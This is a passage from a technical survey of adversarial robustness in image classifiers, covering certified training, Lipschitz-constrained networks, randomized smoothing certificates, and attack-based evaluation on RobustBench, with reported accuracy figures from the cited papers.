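Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss that jumps and is harder to optimise. The lower line can cause such a jump. A common rule sets α = 1 if u is greater than −l, and α = 0 otherwise. For a neuron with a range of −2 to 2, the upper limit on −ReLU(z) is 2 with α = 1 and 0 with α = 0. A tiny change in the weights that moves u past 2 therefore changes the limit by 2. Interval limits do not jump in this way because they do not switch between two values of α.

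Mao and colleagues showed that IBP training also changes the network so that interval bounds are more accurate. In the worked example, intervals overestimate y because the two neurons reach their highest values at different inputs. If the second neuron computed x₁ + x₂/2, both would peak at (1, 1), and the interval limit of 3.5 would be exact. Training on the interval loss favours such weights. A verifier that needs little computation can then certify the network, but the network can learn fewer functions.

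Tighter limits can still help when the perturbation is small. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automatic search to retune several methods, including CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and backward substitution for the output. At ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test pictures classified correctly) and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for pure IBP. The best settings at this ε kept some weight on the tighter limits until the end of training, but at 8/255 that weight had to be close to zero. The advantage of loose limits therefore seems to depend on the size of the perturbation, and part of that advantage in earlier comparisons came from poor tuning.

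### Certified accuracy in 2026

For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP. Four classify CIFAR-10 pictures and two classify TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. CNN-7 is the seven-layer network that most research on certified training uses, and the wide version has more filters per layer. Each network had to pass α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

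| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

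In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these unanswered tasks alone used almost 35 days of computing.

The timeouts make it hard to compare the two networks at 2/255. If every property that timed out were true, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the CNN-7 result only slightly, to at most 36.83%, so larger gains have to come from training.

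Earlier MTL-IBP networks show the same pattern. In the figures that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos collected, a network trained for ε = 2/255 with 80.11% standard accuracy had a certified accuracy of 51.35% without splitting and 63.24% with branch and bound. For 8/255, splitting raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%, probably because training for the larger ε produces a network on which simple bounds are already tight.

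More computing time per picture also brings diminishing returns. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and their comparison of the methods gave the same result. They recommend developing training methods that produce networks needing less computation to verify, rather than extending the time limits.

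Researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test images, which inflates the percentages they publish. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search for settings on CIFAR-10 at both values of ε, using separate images for tuning, and almost all the test results were lower. The competition's figures may also be somewhat inflated for this reason.

### How much accuracy the proofs cost

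The fairest comparison holds the architecture fixed. In their method, AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" by adversarial training. They then train a "student" of the same architecture on a mixture of two losses. One makes it imitate the teacher's class probabilities when under attack, and the other is the interval loss. For CIFAR-10 they report:

| ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
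|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros are extrapolated from ten failures. A verifier that could certify a quarter of the pictures would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time. Even a quarter would be far below the student's result at 2/255.

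At 2/255, the student's standard accuracy is 9.5 percentage points lower than the teacher's. However, we know that the student's true robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%, whereas we know only that the teacher's is at most 72.41%. Someone who needs a guarantee might therefore prefer the student.

At 8/255, the loss in accuracy is almost 20 points, and the student misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered pictures. Such a classifier is probably too inaccurate for any safety-critical product, even with a proof. The teacher also misclassifies most pictures when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps, with an accuracy of 41.99%, which suggests that verification is not the only difficulty.

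Newer training methods have raised certified accuracy mainly at the smaller ε. In the results that Melis and colleagues compiled, plain IBP reaches 35.28% certified accuracy at 8/255, and no newer method for ReLU networks beats it by more than about half a point. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled. But standard accuracy, measured on unaltered pictures, has improved from 48.51% for the same IBP network to 57.19% for the competition's CNN-7, which has nearly the same certified accuracy.

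On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 30.67%, higher than that of the competition's networks, with a standard accuracy of 39.75%. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the competition's CNN-7 has higher standard and certified accuracy than both AD-CERT and the networks Kaulen and colleagues retuned.

### Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits

Another approach avoids most of the verifier's work by restricting how strongly the network can react to any change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if

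|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If a two-class classifier decides by the sign of f, changing its answer means moving f(x) to 0. This requires changing the input x by at least |f(x)|/K, where K is a Lipschitz constant of f. The verifier can compute this bound by running the network once and dividing by K. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces ten years of classifiers designed to be certified this way.

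A small K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. The product is tight if every layer's matrix is orthogonal, meaning that the matrix preserves Euclidean (L2) distances. In the worked example, the first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, and adding the two ReLU outputs contributes another factor of √2. The product is 2, which equals the steepest slope of y in the L2 distance.

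The certificate still does not prove y < 2.5 on the square. The square's corners are √2 from the centre, where y = 0, so the certificate guarantees only y ≤ 2.83. The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the L∞ ball are about 55 times as far from the centre as the nearest points on its surface. Covering all changes of up to 8/255 per colour value would require an L2 radius of about 1.74. Percentages from L2 and L∞ certificates cannot be ranked against each other because the certificates cover different sets of changes.

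Some designs limit the L∞ distance directly. SortNet is a network without ReLUs whose L∞ Lipschitz constant is at most 1. No score can then change by more than ε, so a lead of more than 2ε over every other class is a proof. Melis and colleagues list its results beside those of ReLU networks:

| Network | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |
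| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

The first figure in each cell is standard accuracy and the second is certified accuracy. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also learns from an adversarially trained teacher but imitates its internal features instead of its class probabilities. That paper acknowledges that Lipschitz-based methods are the state of the art for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet leads by more than four points there, which supports this, but falls far behind in the other two columns. Its built-in limit seems to help with large perturbations but handicap it unnecessarily with small ones.

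For the L2 distance, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) addressed another weakness of Lipschitz networks, their small size. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, partly because keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues update the matrices so that they stay nearly orthogonal at every step, and correct the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. At an L2 radius of 1, these networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

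LipNeXt contains no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that if a single-channel convolution that wraps around the picture's edges preserves L2 distances, its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, either 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. They therefore shift some of the features by one position in each direction and use orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Convolutions made it easy to extend the early verifiers from fully connected networks to images, but they were an obstacle in this design, which was built specifically for certification.

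## ImageNet classifiers: statistical certificates from random noise

The photographs in ImageNet fall into 1,000 classes. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each picture has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. In 2019, no exact verifier had handled a network with more than about 100,000 activations, and methods based on bounds had not scaled to networks that classify ImageNet well. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided the problem by certifying a different classifier, built from the network's predictions on noisy copies of the picture.

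Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs and computes no bounds inside it. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the idea to make the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier, but with a looser guarantee. Hu and colleagues have since used Lipschitz networks to produce deterministic certificates on ImageNet, but their method requires a specially designed network.

### A vote over noisy copies

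Let f be an ordinary classifier, the base network. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to the picture x and returns the class that f outputs most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Each colour value gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so σ = 0.5 is very heavy noise.

If an attacker changes the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can change only gradually. Suppose f returns class A with a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2. Then g returns class A for every picture within an L2 distance of

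R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. For scale, an L2 distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps.

### Why the radius is valid

All we know about the base network f is that it returns A with probability p when the noise is centred on x. For the proof, we look for the worst case, which is the f with this property that makes A least likely when the centre moves to x + δ.

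For any noisy picture z, the move changes the probability density by a factor of

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This factor grows as z lies further in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore answers A where the factor is lowest, until it has used up the probability p. That region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves A with a probability of

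Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This bound is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so A keeps its majority. In the example with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least about 91% of the vote, and a change of length 1 leaves it with at least about 63%.

With two classes, the worst f changes the vote just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone. With more classes, an upper limit q on the runner-up's probability can give a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Most researchers set q = 1 − p, which gives the shorter formula σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

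### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute the vote of a neural network over all possible noise exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit p from this count, using a method that overestimates the true probability at most 0.1% of the time.
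4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the confidence limit is about 0.989 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is just under 1.15.

The number of copies sampled also caps the radius. If the true probability is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower limit on p when they all agree is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class for every picture. The cap is 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 2.5σ for 1,000. Raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

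### From ResNet-50 to diffusion denoisers

The base network in the original ImageNet experiments was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Ordinary networks classify very noisy pictures badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. They certified 49% of 500 test pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Adding more noise lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

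A later approach, denoised smoothing, cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base network f, so the theorem still applies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. Such a model expects a picture in the form

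√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α depends on the step of the diffusion process. They therefore pick the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy copy by √α and run the denoiser once. Both this model and the classifier, a transformer called BEiT, were available off the shelf, and neither needed retraining.

Image generators normally denoise in many small steps, adding fresh noise each time, and this tends to invent details. Here a single step worked better. It can leave a dog blurry, but the classifier can still recognise it. Invented details can turn the dog into a sharp picture of another animal, which misleads the classifier.

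*DensePure* (2022) nevertheless uses ten steps, but repeats them 40 times for each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, keep the single step and retrain the classifier instead. They search for noise that the denoiser removes badly, and train the classifier on the resulting pictures. The certified accuracies on ImageNet are:

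| Method | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure* | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The improvement since 2019 is large, but the last two rows are too close to rank. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, so sampling error alone makes their 64% uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. Carlini and colleagues got 54.3% at a radius of 1, but *DensePure* reports 59.8% from rerunning their method with the same models.

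No single classifier achieves all the results in a row, either, because researchers report the result from the best noise level for each radius. The system of Carlini and colleagues needs σ = 1 for the two largest radii, but at that noise level it certifies only 50.0% at a radius of 0.5.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets σ separately for each image. It proves that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed network computes σ and has its own certified radius, within which σ doesn't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On ImageNet, this system certifies 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at a radius of 2. In the same comparison, a fixed σ of 0.5 gives 64.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1 gives 47.8% and 24.0%. The method therefore covers a wider range of radii with one classifier,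 but at each of these two radii the better fixed σ certifies more images.

### The cost per picture

Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and reported a latency of 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. One certificate takes about four hours if that figure is for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is for each batch. *DensePure* needs 400 denoiser runs per noisy copy, or four million per picture at the same sample size.

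Smaller pictures take much less time. Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture for standard smoothing with 10,000 copies and 23 seconds for their own method.

Predicting a class without a radius also takes much less computation. With 100 copies, the ResNet-50 system took 0.15 seconds per picture and abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. A developer could therefore certify the classifier on test pictures in advance and use fewer copies in operation, but new pictures would then have no certificates.

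Several researchers have tried to reduce the sampling, some by using fewer noisy copies for easy pictures and others by using tighter confidence limits. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. The method approximates most of the network by a linear function near the picture, works out how noise would spread through it, and samples from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices, and it does not require training on noise. However, the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling that distribution, not the error of the linear approximation. Without a separate limit on the approximation error, the resulting radius is closer to an estimate than to the original kind of certificate.

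### What the guarantee covers

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to ten invalid certificates should be expected in every 10,000. Taking more samples can make this chance much smaller but never zero, whereas a sound verifier that works with bounds has no such sampling error.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. It does not show that ResNet-50 or BEiT is robust when run once on the picture without noise, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier. Even then, an attacker may be able to stay within the certified radius and push the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

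The limits are most severe for L∞ changes because, as with Lipschitz certificates, covering an L∞ ball takes an L2 radius √d times as large, where d is the number of inputs. For ImageNet √d is about 388, so an L2 radius of 3 covers L∞ changes of only about 2/255. Even the best system in the table certifies fewer than 30% of pictures at that radius. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of about 12.2, and certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

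Changing the type of noise does not solve this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed L∞ radius for all base classifiers must grow in proportion to √d in almost every pixel. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise concludes that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

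One reply is that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging every 4 by 4 block of a 224-pixel-wide picture gives a 56-pixel-wide one with a quarter of the noise. If the extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, σ can grow with the width of the picture and the L∞ radius need not shrink. But at a fixed resolution, the noise needed to certify a radius of 8/255 is still far too strong.

Another response is to learn more about the base network than one probability. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves its limit, of order 1/√d for L∞, only for methods that use that probability alone, and suggests using extra information to get past it. Double sampling also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists it among the few attempts to solve the problem.

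Some researchers argue that L2 certificates also weaken with dimension, but with Gaussian noise the L2 radius shrinks only if σ has to shrink too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the L2 radius of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the radius of that ball is about σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the limit is roughly 5σ for images of any size.

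### Networks other than convolutional ones

The theorem assumes only that f takes a list of numbers and returns a class, so f can contain convolutions, loops or attention, and its activation functions need not be ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues used a transformer as the classifier for their ImageNet results. On CIFAR-10, they compared a transformer with a convolutional network, both fine-tuned on denoised pictures. At a radius of 0.5, the transformer reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% and the convolutional network 63.8%, although the transformer had also learned from a larger collection of pictures.

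Researchers have used the same certificate outside image classification. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) puts a diffusion denoiser in front of audio classifiers, which gave better certificates than training on noise, except at small radii with σ = 0.5. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths a language model that detects attacks in network traffic. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies the certificate's formula to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight.

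A recurrent classifier that reads sensor values or sound samples could use the certificate unchanged, since f can include all of the classifier's steps. Text is harder because one cannot add Gaussian noise to a word. Adding noise to the vectors that represent words gives a certificate for small changes to those vectors, but the certificate may not cover replacing one word with another. Researchers have also applied smoothing to reinforcement-learning policies.

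Yet the standard tests for randomized smoothing are still CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The theorem cannot be the reason, since it would apply just as well to a recurrent network.

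## RobustBench: measuring the robustness of image classifiers by attack

For the image classifiers that appear most robust, researchers have measured accuracy under attack but have not proved robustness. RobustBench, the most widely used place to compare such results, is a public leaderboard that tests every network with the same set of attacks.

### From adversarial examples to the L∞ ball

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small for people to notice could make good image classifiers fail. They found such altered pictures, now called adversarial examples, near virtually every test picture. This was puzzling because the same networks did well on new pictures. Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples are extremely rare but densely spread, like the rational numbers among the reals, so a test set almost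 never contains one although one is always close by.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation, that the networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by 8/255, and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount, increases the sum by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only 0.02, which explains why testing with random noise had not revealed the problem.

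The same reasoning gives a fast attack, which moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction increases the network's loss. Since ε is the most any value may change, the altered image lies at a corner of the L∞ ball. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later made this ball the standard test. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), their work set the usual benchmark for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and many people who write verifiers adopted the same ball.

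### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Madry and colleagues replaced the single large step with many small ones. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random picture in the ball and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))).

Here L is the loss for the correct class y, and its gradient ∇L shows whether raising each colour value would increase the loss. The attack moves each value by α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection P then returns any value outside the ball or the valid colour range to the nearest permitted value.

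Suppose a colour value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2, so the attack may change the value to anything between 92 and 108. If the random start is 105 and the gradient stays positive, the attack moves the value to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Eight steps are enough to cross the range, and training commonly uses ten. The attack can still end at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an image with a higher loss exists elsewhere in the ball.

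Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. It looks for network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over training pictures of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training step by nine.

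Adversarially trained networks also overfit in an unusual way. Their accuracy on attacked test pictures can fall during training while the training loss still improves. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), the most effective remedy so far is to train on millions of extra pictures generated by a diffusion model.

### Gradient masking

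Many other defences looked better than adversarial training until researchers attacked them properly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six of these completely and the other partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though most of the developers had tried to test their defences against attacks designed to defeat them.

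Gradient masking is the usual reason a defence seems more robust than it is. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. Tiny changes almost never alter the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. The developer measures no loss of accuracy, but a change of 8 steps can still push many values to the next multiple. An attacker who leaves out the rounding when computing the gradient finds these changes easily.

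Randomness can also hide gradients, so attackers average the gradient over many runs. Researchers still sometimes miss this. Yagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, built classifiers on the internal features of a diffusion model and reported that they were much more robust than an ordinary transformer, without any adversarial training. When Huang, Chen and Lin averaged over the random noise, accuracy under attack fell substantially. With the noise fixed, they found that features of this kind were more robust than an ordinary network against very small changes, but not competitive with adversarial training.

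### AutoAttack and the rules of the leaderboard

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein wanted a test that would catch most such mistakes without an expert having to design a new attack each time. Their AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
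- Targeted APGD-DLR aims at particular wrong classes and replaces the loss with a ratio of differences between scores. If a network multiplies all its scores by a large number, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero, but the ratio stays the same.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, instead of the highest loss within the ball.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so masking gradients doesn't stop it.

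Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. In all but one case, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, grew out of these results. It accepts a defence only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it runs no optimisation loop when classifying. The second rule excludes randomized smoothing, although the paper notes that smoothing has a provable guarantee. The RobustBench tutorial shows how much the choice of attack matters even for an accepted network. The network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without an attack, 29 under plain PGD, and 26 under low-compute versions of just two AutoAttack components.

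AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, includes a defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and an attack designed for that defence reduced it to 7.4%. The maintainers therefore invite outside attacks and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

### Convolutional networks and transformers at the top

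Bunzel points out in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest leaderboard entries date from 2024, so the leader may not be the most robust model published since. The table adds a later transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). ImageNet entries are tested at a smaller ε of 4/255.

| Pictures and ε | Network | Type | Year | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
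|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, first on the leaderboard | CNN | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | XCiT-L12, best transformer on the leaderboard | Transformer | 2022 | 91.73% | 57.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, not on the leaderboard | Transformer | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, first on the leaderboard | Transformer | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
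| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L, best CNN on the leaderboard | CNN | 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |

Convolutional networks dominate the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the best transformer ranks only 43rd. This seems to reflect a shortage of training images, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. *SORA* (2026) likewise finds that small transformers generally trail convolutional networks when trained only on small datasets. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with and without generated images. Its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% without them and 73.8% when they made up 90% of the training mixture. The leading convolutional network also trained mostly on generated images, using 300 million distinct ones.

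Convolutional networks no longer clearly outperform transformers, and the two score about the same when trained on similar data. Huang, Chen and Lin trained both on 20 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The WideResNet, a convolutional network, scored 67.86% and the transformer 67.68%. On ImageNet, their convolutional network scored 0.9 points higher than their transformer.

Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little, because sources can differ by more than two percentage points on the same network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the second-placed Swin-L network at 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, measured on 1,000 pictures, whereas the leaderboard gives 59.56%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) suppresses small deviations of a network's hidden features from their average.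 Bunzel lists its CIFAR-10 network at 75.28%, which would put it above every network in the table, but the leaderboard's page gives 73.10%, and neither source explains the difference.

All these networks lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared the robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. But the leaderboard's ordinary WideResNet, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, classifies none correctly under attack.

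### What scaling studies predict

The CIFAR-10 record rose from 44% with the work of Madry and colleagues to 71% by 2023. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much further it could rise with more computing power. They found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training, and that some of the best results were difficult to reproduce exactly.

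Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, their main formula for the loss is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. Poorer generated pictures raise E, so more of them cannot fully make up for low quality.

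According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million. A larger budget then produced 73.71%, the highest figure in the table.

The formula predicts a plateau near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The leading network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, and it is based on only one family of architectures. The 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reached with a transformer fits the predicted slow growth but is weak evidence about the plateau.

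To find out what might cause the plateau, three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. By their criteria, 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most people saw the same wrong object as the network. If people got all the other attacked pictures right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

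The 90% figure doesn't measure how robust people are, because it comes from only three colleagues and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at them. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%. These pictures also matter for verification. If a picture of a horse can be changed into a convincing picture of something else within the ball, the specification "always answer horse" is wrong, and proving that a network meets it would prove that the network mislabels that picture.

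### Comparing attacks with proofs

At 8/255, the leading network scores 73.71% under attack, while the convolutional network from the 2026 verification competition has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The difference of 38 points is not a measure of how much attacks miss, since the two figures belong to different networks. Let A be the first network's accuracy under attack and R₁ its unknown true robust accuracy. Let C be the second network's certified accuracy and R₂ its true robust accuracy. Then

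A − C = (A − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − C).

The first bracket is weakness that the attacks missed, the second is the difference between the networks, and the third is how loose the proofs are. Only the third has a known limit, since a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 points. The other 37 points must come from missed weaknesses or from the difference between the networks.

Most of that difference probably comes from size and training data. In the AD-CERT experiment, certified training lowered accuracy under attack by only about 5 points. The leader scores some 32 points above that experiment's adversarially trained teacher, a much smaller network that also had no certified training. Attacks would have to miss a huge number of the leader's errors to explain this gap. Nobody has ruled that out, since no verifier can handle the network. Certified networks also may not gain as much from being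 larger, and the wider network in the competition did slightly worse at 8/255.

At 2/255 the gap is smaller. The best transformer of Huang, Chen and Lin reaches 91.74% under attack, compared with a certified accuracy of 66.04% for the competition's network. Because of timeouts, that network's true robust accuracy could be up to 6.6 points higher, so loose proofs may account for about a quarter of the difference.

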